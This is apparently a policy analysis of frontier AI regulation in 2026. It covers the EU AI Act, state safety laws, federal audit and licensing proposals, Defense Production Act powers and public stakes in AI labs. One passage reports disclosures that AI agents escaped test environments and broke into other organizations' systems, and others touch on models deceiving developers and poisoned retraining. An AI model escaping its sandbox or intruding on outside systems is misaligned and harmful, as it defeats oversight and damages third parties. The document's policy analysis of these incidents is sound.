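The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The company must keep technical documentation, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation requirements.

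The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk once its training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and may argue that its model does not belong in the category. The Commission can also add models trained with less computing. Developers must test their models, including by attacking them, reduce the serious risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

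A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that refuse must show the Commission that they comply in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined. Signatories promise to bring in independent evaluators for the most serious risks, with exceptions, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined just for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. However, developers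 don't need permission to launch a model, and the Commission usually intervenes only once it is on sale.

The Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A product built only for those purposes, such as Claude Gov, would probably be exempt. The Act still covers a model on general sale that an army also uses, but it does not govern the army's use of it.

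### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, October 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. On December 4 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month.

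Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that an agent loose on the internet meets that description. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and nobody planned these break-ins. The Commission has a better case if the model was already on the market, since the developer then had a continuing duty to manage the model's risks and report serious incidents.

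If the lawyers are right, the Act has a gap for models that companies use internally before launch, which may be their most capable. California's law is stronger on this point because it expressly covers catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers "catastrophic" risks, defined as risks that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

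| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who bears the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same |
| What they report to the state | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
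| Who receives the reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million after that |

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and update it periodically.

The companies write these frameworks themselves. California can penalize a company for breaking the promises in its published framework, but the state has little way to learn of a breach. Early drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside audits. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports that lawmakers removed those clauses. Ball thought this was probably for the better, because the drafts never settled who would do the audits or who would vet the auditors.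 SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, so a whistleblower may be the state's best source of information about breaches.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model under California's new law, SB 53. Within 24 hours the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had broken the law and could owe millions of dollars. The two sides argued online about ambiguous wording in OpenAI's safety plan, with no trusted body to settle the question. Even a proven violation would cost a frontier company little. At its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends $1 million on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. If a company were found to have broken its own safety plan, the reaction of customers and insurers might hurt it more than the fine.

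### Whether federal law will replace state law

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and Congress had not preempted the three frontier laws by early December 2026. California was still working out how to apply SB 53 in November 2026, when Ziosi (2026) pointed out in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices would affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

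The federal law proposed in OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would override state rules on "the same frontier safety risks". The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could cancel state law in a day, but the federal tests, standards and certified assessors meant to replace it might take years to build, leaving companies subject to neither in the meantime. Because the three laws already resemble one another, complying with all of them should not cost a large developer much more than complying with one. That weakens the case for preemption until the federal system works.

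In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a narrower form of preemption that would avoid the gap. A company could satisfy a state rule by meeting a federal one, but only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well. States could still set stricter rules.

### Who could stop a release under the federal proposals

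OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The company would have to publish the findings and its response. Private auditors would also check each large developer every year. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that the evaluation would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with them. On its present budget, CAISI would probably miss many deadlines, although OpenAI asks Congress to fund and staff it first.

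Anthropic's rival plan, published eight days later, would set up a testing system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with the blocking power that Amodei favors. The two companies agree on mandatory testing but disagree about what should happen after a bad result.

ARI would give the government more power than OpenAI would. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for every developer's safety framework, and government examiners would check the framework and the developer's conduct. The plan covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. SB 53 uses a revenue threshold instead of a spending threshold, so its heaviest duties do not apply to a well-funded laboratory with no revenue. ARI would also require quarterly confidential reports on how far a company has automated its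 own AI research.

ARI's plan would let senior officials halt development, internal use or release in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before a judge by June 15. The actual controls lasted until June 30, and no court examined the evidence during that time.

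US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Ball describes its approach to frontier AI as very close to his own proposal for licensed private auditors. By September OpenAI was backing another bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested in July that such a body could resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate one another under federal supervision.

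| Law or proposal | Who sets the standards | Who checks | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Legislators, with a code of practice for the details | The Commission | The Commission, usually after launch |
| California, SB 53 | Each developer | No one routinely | Only the developer |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Congress and CAISI; developers write their own frameworks | CAISI before release, private auditors every year | Only the developer |
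| Ball's proposal, which the Great American AI Act draft resembles | Each developer at first; later auditors or an agency | Private auditors licensed by the government | No one directly, though a company might need a certificate to operate |
| ARI | A federal regulator | Government examiners, later with private help | The government, for 72 hours before it must go to court |

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) argues against any system of government approval. Lyons contends that a certificate of safety would give false confidence, because a language model can respond to an almost unlimited range of requests, whereas a drug has fixed chemical properties that a trial can measure. The cost of approval would also burden startups most. Lyons would rely instead on lawsuits after harm occurs and on companies' own caution, which led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview.

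Lyons is right about certificates, because no test can establish that a model is safe in every use. But a regulator can stop a release when a test finds a specific danger, such as a reliable method for attacking power stations, without certifying every other model as safe. Lawsuits are a poor substitute for regulation where the harm could exceed what any company can pay. Lyons has a stronger argument about startups, which is why every American plan in the table exempts small developers from its heaviest duties.

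### Ball's plan for independent verification organizations

Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI strategy and later became a critic of its unwritten rules on releases. He set out his alternative in *What Should Be Done*, an essay that the Foundation for American Innovation dates to June 26, 2026. Others call the auditors he has in mind independent verification organizations. The system would work in five steps:

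1. Congress turns the state laws into a federal duty, so that each leading company writes and publishes a safety framework.
2. Private groups apply to a federal agency or council for a license to audit. One group might specialize in hacking, another in biology and another in how companies use AI to build better AI.
3. The auditors work inside the companies and check whether each one follows its own framework. They might do this continuously, with the help of AI, instead of once a year.
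4. A company that passes gets a certificate. The government could require one, buy only from certified companies, or give them some protection from lawsuits. Insurers and large customers might insist on a certificate anyway.
5. As auditors learn what works at different companies, they or a government agency write common standards.

Ball prefers private auditors because they could pay specialists far more than the government can, buy computing power quickly and change their methods without waiting for new rules. He also thinks foreign governments would trust private auditors more than an American agency. He would leave testing that depends on secret intelligence to the national security agencies.

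The plan regulates companies rather than individual models, an approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) defended in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Companies release models often and may soon update them daily, which would make it hard to say when a new model begins. Thresholds based on computing power also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. And a review of a finished product would miss a company's internal use of its models.

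Ball has interests in the outcome. He disclosed in the June essay that he would soon work for OpenAI, which supports the general idea. He has also advised a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing and held a small stake in a startup that insures AI risks. His argument should still be judged on its merits, but these ties make it more important to ask what would keep the auditors honest.

### Auditors who check companies against their own rules

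Critics of such a system object that the company writes the rules and that it pays the auditor, either of which could make a clean audit meaningless.

Ball answers the complaint about rules by arguing that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard and that the leading companies are best placed to try. He adds that auditing even an imperfect plan would show whether the company keeps its promises, and that experience would lead to better plans. This is a good reason to start with companies' frameworks but not to stop there, because a company that promised very little would pass easily. A company that was breaking a promise could also weaken it just before an audit.

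Ball compares his auditors to accountants, who let investors trust a company's published accounts. Accountants check every American public company against the same principles, which an outside board writes under federal oversight. Ball's first stage has no such common standards, and AI auditing would gain them only at his fifth step.

To deal with the problem, ARI would eventually let private auditors help decide whether a company follows its own framework, but only the government could decide whether that framework is good enough. The regulator would raise its minimum safety requirement as companies showed what was feasible, and could never lower it.

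The complaint about payment is harder to answer. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) questions the incentives and independence of verification organizations, and Ball himself had listed capture by the industry among their likely failures. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so losing one client could cost an auditor a large part of its income. In accounting, Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and after Enron collapsed in 2001 Congress created a federal board to inspect auditors.

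More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter proposing that AI companies not own or govern their evaluators. Evaluators would keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the companies, and accept no payment that depended on their findings. These conditions would have ruled out Arthur Andersen's consulting for companies it audited, but a company could still decline to rehire a strict auditor.

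ARI goes further by proposing that companies pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would use them to pay the auditors. No auditor could get more than a set share of its revenue from one company, and auditors would rotate. Once the private market matured, the company would choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would choose another. If the two auditors' findings differed markedly, a review would follow. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body with a similar purpose, which would accredit and fund evaluators.

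Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed protecting certified companies from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If the auditors were weak, a company could in effect buy this immunity by paying for an audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". ARI would grant no immunity, and OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors". To encourage voluntary audits, a legislature could instead make certification a condition of government contracts, which would leave injured people free to sue.

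Auditors also need access and workable methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that even the best outside assessments today lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. That problem would remain no matter who paid the auditors, and it would affect government examiners too.

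### What happened in other industries

In RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied how verification works outside AI by comparing seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

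Their clearest finding is that companies often fail to follow rules when no one else checks. American health regulators at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess their own protection of patient data. When officials began auditing a sample, they found widespread violations. The Pentagon also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections such as a second login step, and many contractors now need an outside assessment before they can win work. This evidence counts strongly against leaving SB 53 without audits.

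Private checks can also fail. In the payment card industry, companies use approved tools to scan their networks for weaknesses. Independent researchers found that some of these tools missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses could still get a certificate. A federal license for AI auditors would therefore do little unless the government also tested the auditors' work, as ARI proposes.

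Government enforcement also had problems. The health regulator's investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 people at one point, while complaints and breaches rose. A program that approves cloud services for federal use became so slow that some agencies used unapproved ones. Officials left the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unchanged for more than a decade. These cases support Ball's doubts about government capacity. However, a regulator examining a handful of AI companies would have a far smaller task than one responsible for more than a million health care organizations. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly says that because there are about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent.

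The electricity industry combined the two approaches. For years an industry council wrote voluntary reliability standards, which some companies did not fully follow. After a huge blackout in 2003, Congress made the standards enforceable. The industry still drafts them, and a federal commission approves and enforces them, though they have not always matched the best available practice. Ball's plan could develop similarly if Congress gave an agency the power to reject the auditors' standards.

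RAND could not determine which system produced the best security, because too little information on results is public. The comparison also applies better to some AI risks than others. An auditor can use methods similar to those in other industries to confirm that a company stores its model weights securely, but has no comparable checklist for whether a model might deceive its developers.

### Constitutional limits on release licensing

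An American law that required permission to release a model would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially reluctant to allow a "prior restraint", a rule that stops people from publishing until an official approves. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court held that the board had to decide quickly and go to court itself to ban a film, and that a judge then had to rule promptly.

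These safeguards apply to a model only if releasing it counts as speech. The nearest precedents concern ordinary computer code. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that a programmer's encryption code was speech and that the government could not require a license before he published it. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its rules. In 2001 the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech, but it gave the government more room to regulate what the code does when a computer runs it.

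These cases are hard to apply to model weights. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but no one can read weights that way, so weights seem more like a machine than like speech. However, researchers study and modify published weights, and a language model mainly produces language. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI output is speech, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide what an AI may say. If this is right, a ban on distributing the weights would also restrict speech.

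In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the status of weights unclear and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. This is sensible advice for Congress, because the safeguards would burden a regulator little and would help a law survive whichever way the courts ruled on weights. ARI's emergency power already comes close to the *Freedman* model, because it sets a short deadline, requires the government to go to court and provides for an expedited ruling. The June export controls had no such safeguards.

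A refusal to license a model would be much harder to defend in court if it were based on the model's opinions or political bias than if it were based on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks or help build a pathogen. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that the First Amendment is an obstacle to regulating the documents in which companies set out their models' values.

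Laws that only require disclosure are less likely to be struck down, but they can still be challenged because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. SB 53 mainly requires companies to report on tests, safeguards and incidents, which is closer to the factual disclosure that courts usually allow. A company could still object to publishing its opinion of how catastrophic its product might be.

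## Compelled supply, public shares and government-run projects

Licenses and audits can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but they cannot make it supply a model to a government it has turned down. American law gives the president some power to compel supply. A government could also take shares in an AI company, or build models in a laboratory it controls.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

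Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to mobilize industry for the Korean War. The original act had seven titles, one of which let the government requisition property. Congress let that title and three others expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The remaining act lets the president direct a company's production in several ways but gives him no general power to seize the company.

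| Power | What it could require of an AI company | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders (Title I) | Serve the government before other customers | Routine in defense purchasing, including software |
| Compelled contracts and allocation (Title I) | Accept a government contract, or divide its services among users as the president directs | Rationing of aluminum and copper in the Korean War; medical supplies in the pandemic |
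| Financial support (Title III) | Nothing compulsory; the government offers loans, purchases and subsidies | Munitions, minerals and energy |
| Information demands (Title VII) | Report on its work and capacity | The AI reporting rules of 2023 |

A company that receives a priority order must fill it ahead of its other work and pass the priority on to its own suppliers. For an AI company, this would matter most when computing power was short, because the Pentagon's requests would run before those of ordinary customers. The cloud firms that own most of the computers would also have to give the order priority.

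The power to compel contracts goes much further, because it lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defense. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites research by James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, who found that presidents had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Courts have therefore said little about its limits.

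The reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 order also covered training runs and model weights. They relied on the Defense Production Act's much milder power to demand information. Republicans still called them overreach, and they ended when President Trump revoked the order. A later president could bring them back without a new law while the act is in force. The maximum fine for refusing is only $10,000, but the act also allows up to a year in prison.

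### Whether it could remove Claude's limits

In February 2026, Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the act's compulsory powers against Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials spoke of using the company's software even without its consent. Some experts told the Associated Press that such a use of the act would be unprecedented. Three days later, according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favor of the supply-chain designation, so no court ruled on it.

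The legal answer depends on what the government demands. If it had ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without its usage policy, but without changing the model, it could have argued that it was asking for an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could have replied that its restrictions are part of the service and that nobody gets Claude without them. Commerce Department rules give a company some support, because it may normally reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms. But the department can override both exceptions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought neither side had "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favors the government.

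Meeting this demand alone would have given the Pentagon most of what it wanted, because without the usage policy, only the model's trained refusals would have restricted how the Pentagon could use it.

To remove those refusals, the government would have had to make Anthropic retrain Claude, which looks much more like ordering a new product. The act's definition of "services" does include developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has become skeptical of presidents who find sweeping economic powers in vague statutes, and it recently struck down most of the administration's emergency tariffs on that basis. A decade ago, a magistrate judge in New York also refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. The FBI had relied on a weaker law than the Defense Production Act, so the case helps Anthropic only by analogy. Anthropic could also argue that training a model expresses the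 company's values and that the First Amendment protects it from having to express others. No court has settled that argument.

Compelled retraining would also give the government more reason to fear a "poisoned" model if the engineers doing the work considered the legal order wrong.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) states that the president must also find that a material is scarce, critical and not otherwise obtainable without serious disruption to the civilian market. Such a finding would have been hard to defend because Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other suppliers.

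Because the act carries criminal penalties, a company would probably obey under protest and ask a judge for an emergency order within days. Baker has observed that such a power can lead companies to agree even if no one invokes it. Anthropic, however, refused Hegseth's terms while the threat still stood.

### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* records an extension to September 30, 2026. A stopgap spending bill then moved the date to December 11, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The House passed the bill with that extension (American Subcontractors Association, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*), and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New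 Defense Production Starts* reports that it became law in early September. The act was therefore still in force in early December, but most of it was due to lapse within days unless Congress extended it again.

Two lapses in the past 40 years suggest what would follow. The first, from October 1990 to August 1991, covered the whole Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush used other statutes to keep military orders first in line. During the second, from October to November 2025, agencies could not issue new contracts with priority ratings, but existing ones continued and agencies could arguably place new priority orders under them, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The power to demand information expires, but a few provisions do not, including one that protects companies from some antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement.

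Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned in February that using the act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The act still had bipartisan support in the House Financial Services Committee, which voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill to renew it until 2031. The bill would also limit the president's use of Title I to dealing with a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This would restrict him less than it seems to, because he declares national emergencies himself. By mid-August, no senator had introduced a matching bill.

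Libertarians object that the Defense Production Act has spread into ordinary economic policy. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. In October 2026 the administration announced that it would use the act to raise fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). A president willing to use a defense law to lower gasoline prices could easily call frontier AI essential to national defense.

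### Public shares in AI companies

The Trump administration has also taken shares in private companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) lists chipmakers, miners and quantum computing firms among them, and says the government often got its shares in return for federal money that originally came without that condition. In July 2025 the mining company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock and become its largest shareholder. The Pentagon relied on Title III of the Defense Production Act, which does not explicitly mention buying shares.

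The government's best-known holding is its 9.9% stake in Intel, which it took in August 2025 under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidizes chip factories. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The stake gave the government almost no control over the company.

| Stake | Size | What votes or vetoes it carries |
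|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | 9.9% | No board seat or special access to information; the government votes with the board on most matters |
| US Steel, 2025 | One "golden share", with no claim on profits | The president can veto listed decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants |
| Sam Altman's reported proposal, 2026 | 5% of each leading AI company | Ordinary votes at most, unless a deal adds more |
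| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, 2026 | 50% of the largest AI companies | Half the ownership, and seats on the board |

Altman had been promoting public ownership for months before it became a public issue. OpenAI published a plan in April for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, and Altman first raised the idea with Trump in 2025, TechSpot reports. The Financial Times reported that Altman suggested a 5% stake from each leading company (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic was reportedly not involved in the talks.

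Sanders's bill, announced on June 2, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares, as Fortune (2026) explains. The government would therefore get the shares without having to buy them. Two law professors had proposed a similar tax. Sanders wants the public to be able to "stop what's bad" as well as share the profits, the Miami Herald reports. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks opposed the bill but admitted that it appealed even to conservatives, according to Ma (2026). Trump spoke favorably of public stakes.

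A 5% stake would give the government little control over a company. If OpenAI reached the $1 trillion valuation it was reportedly seeking, 5% would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American, but a shareholder with 5% of the votes cannot block a model's release. Even Sanders's 50% stake might give less control than it appears to, because of how the two leading companies' boards are chosen. As of late 2025, a nonprofit foundation appointed OpenAI's board, and a trust could choose most of Anthropic's. A law that gave the government shares without changing these arrangements would not change who controls the companies. If Congress mainly wants a say over dangerous releases, either a licensing law or a golden share with a veto over those releases would be more effective than a large stake.

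A stake also gives the government a reason to protect its investment. Officials might hesitate to impose anything like the June export controls on a company in which the public owned $50 billion of shares. If OpenAI gave the government shares and Anthropic did not, the government would also profit from favoring OpenAI. Altman's version reduces that problem by including all the leading companies, but the government would still have an incentive to be lenient with the industry as a whole.

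Investors told Axios that the offer looked like an attempt to win favor with the administration. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) say in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of public ownership. Whether citizens gained any influence would depend on who voted the shares. If the White House did, the stake would add to the president's power over companies that already depend on his goodwill.

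A deal giving the government shares in the AI companies would probably need an act of Congress, since the CHIPS Act does not cover them. The MP Materials purchase suggests that the government could use the Defense Production Act instead, but the pending House bill would prevent most such purchases. It would keep the government's holding in any company below 15% and allow a purchase only if the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms, a condition that frontier AI companies preparing to sell shares to the public could hardly claim to meet.

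### Laboratories that a state owns or sponsors

A government can gain far more control by owning the laboratory and hiring someone else to run it. The United States has used this arrangement, called government-owned, contractor-operated, since the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Army owned the Los Alamos laboratory, and the University of California ran it under contract from 1943, employing the scientists and handling pay and supplies. The government held all five decision rights: it could see all the work, decided what the bomb was for, controlled what anyone published, kept the designs and materials, and owned the site. Companies ran the project's main factories on similar terms. DuPont asked for a profit of one dollar to build and operate the plutonium plant at Hanford.

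A federally funded research and development center is a looser arrangement. A university, nonprofit or company runs it under a long-term agreement with a government sponsor and does most of its work for the government. It can see sensitive government and industry information that ordinary contractors cannot, and in return it must avoid competing with private firms. (Los Alamos now belongs to this category too.)

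The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded Lincoln Laboratory in 1951, at the Air Force's request, to design a computerized air defense system for North America. The Air Force set the purpose, could see all of the work and decided how to use the system. MIT chose the researchers, ran the laboratory and could refuse work it thought unsuitable for a university. In 1958 MIT declined to manage the system's final engineering, so a new nonprofit, MITRE, took that over. IBM built the computers and kept its commercial business.

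A center like Lincoln Laboratory could test companies' AI models and hold copies of their weights without selling a rival product. It would need far less money than a laboratory that trained frontier models. If Congress chose a sponsor other than the Pentagon or the Commerce Department, the center would also separate testing from the departments that punish suppliers. A laboratory like Los Alamos makes sense only if the government wants to decide whether to build a model and what kind to build.

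### Proposals for a national or allied project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. A year later, Trump ordered the Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission, which combines the national laboratories' computers and scientific data in one AI platform. His order compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission relies on private companies as partners and leaves them in charge of their own models.

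In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together with private companies. The partnership would begin with an agreement on a pilot project. If the pilot went well, governments would gradually invest more, bring the remaining frontier projects into the partnership, and then seek agreements with adversaries. Members would carry out the largest training runs at a few heavily secured sites. Belfield thinks such a project would be safer, more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than one run by a technology giant or a single state.

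The main incentive to join would be access to advanced chips. Belfield would back the partnership with an international inspection agency and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries the agency had certified. This could work because few firms make the equipment. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with at least six makers for each sensitive nuclear item under international control.

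Belfield's plan assumes that better models will keep needing far more computing power, and it would be much less attractive if they did not. Grogan argues that this assumption had already failed by early 2026, partly because the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported training a strong reasoning model for under $6 million. Leading companies have since raised their spending enormously, which supports Belfield's assumption. But their lead over open-weight models is only about half a year in cyber work, so a partnership that controlled the biggest training runs could not keep an ability from others for long.

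Absorbing existing projects would probably be the hardest step for governments. Frontier AI companies already have products, customers around the world and investors who paid for future profits, whereas no company was selling atomic bombs in 1942. Money would also be a bigger obstacle than the comparison with the 1940s suggests. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in total, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. At its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone spends that much on computing and infrastructure in less than a year.

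Allies would have reason to ask for firm guarantees before joining. British scientists worked at Los Alamos under a wartime agreement, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped Americans from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. A treaty approved by the Senate would protect today's allies better than the wartime agreement protected Britain.

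### Soft nationalization and its triggers

An article in the Cairo Review predicts that soft nationalization in the United States will proceed in stages. In the first, visibility, companies report on their training runs, computing clusters and accidents. In the second, conditional permission, officials gain a say over some training runs, customers and releases. In the third, companies develop some models in classified facilities, and the government directs part of their capacity and helps them get chips and power. A full takeover would become a serious option only if those measures failed or a crisis occurred.

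Four events could speed this up:

- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold, such as finding unknown software flaws or making biological engineering much easier.
- The government learns too late about a major training run or a jump in capability.
- The military comes to depend on frontier models for operations and demands assured access to them.
- China makes a breakthrough, or a rival pairs frontier models with its armed forces in a way that threatens the American lead.

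By December 2026 two of these had arguably happened. Mythos Preview had crossed the first threshold by Anthropic's account, and the military was struggling to replace Claude. There was no public sign of the other two, although officials reportedly suspected that someone in China had gained access to Mythos.

The thesis explains the June release controls well, because officials gained a say over releases without owning anything. It explains the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic less well. A state absorbing its most capable companies would likely tighten its hold on the supplier it depended on most, but the Pentagon threatened to do so for three days and then ordered Anthropic out of its systems. The stages are also so broad that almost any new contact between government and industry counts as progress toward state control, which makes them better at describing the range of possible outcomes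 than at predicting the next one.

Legal obstacles will probably keep Washington from taking over an AI company outright. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. One surviving law lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but Congress wrote it for factories and mines, and it is doubtful that it would apply to a model running on rented computers. The Constitution would also require the government to pay the owners. If the government seized OpenAI or Anthropic, it would still have to rent computers from the cloud companies or seize those companies as well.

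### What earlier state projects achieved

Supporters of a government project say it would protect model weights better than private companies can. Companies need the government's help against the most capable foreign agencies, but the government's own record of keeping secrets is poor. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb from inside Los Alamos, and the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, closely copied the American design. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Criminals and foreign states soon used them, including in an attack that disrupted British hospitals. Stolen weights would be easier to use than the bomb design was, because a thief would need only enough chips to run them, while the Soviets still had to build reactors. Secure facilities are therefore worth having, but private companies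 can use them just as a state laboratory can.

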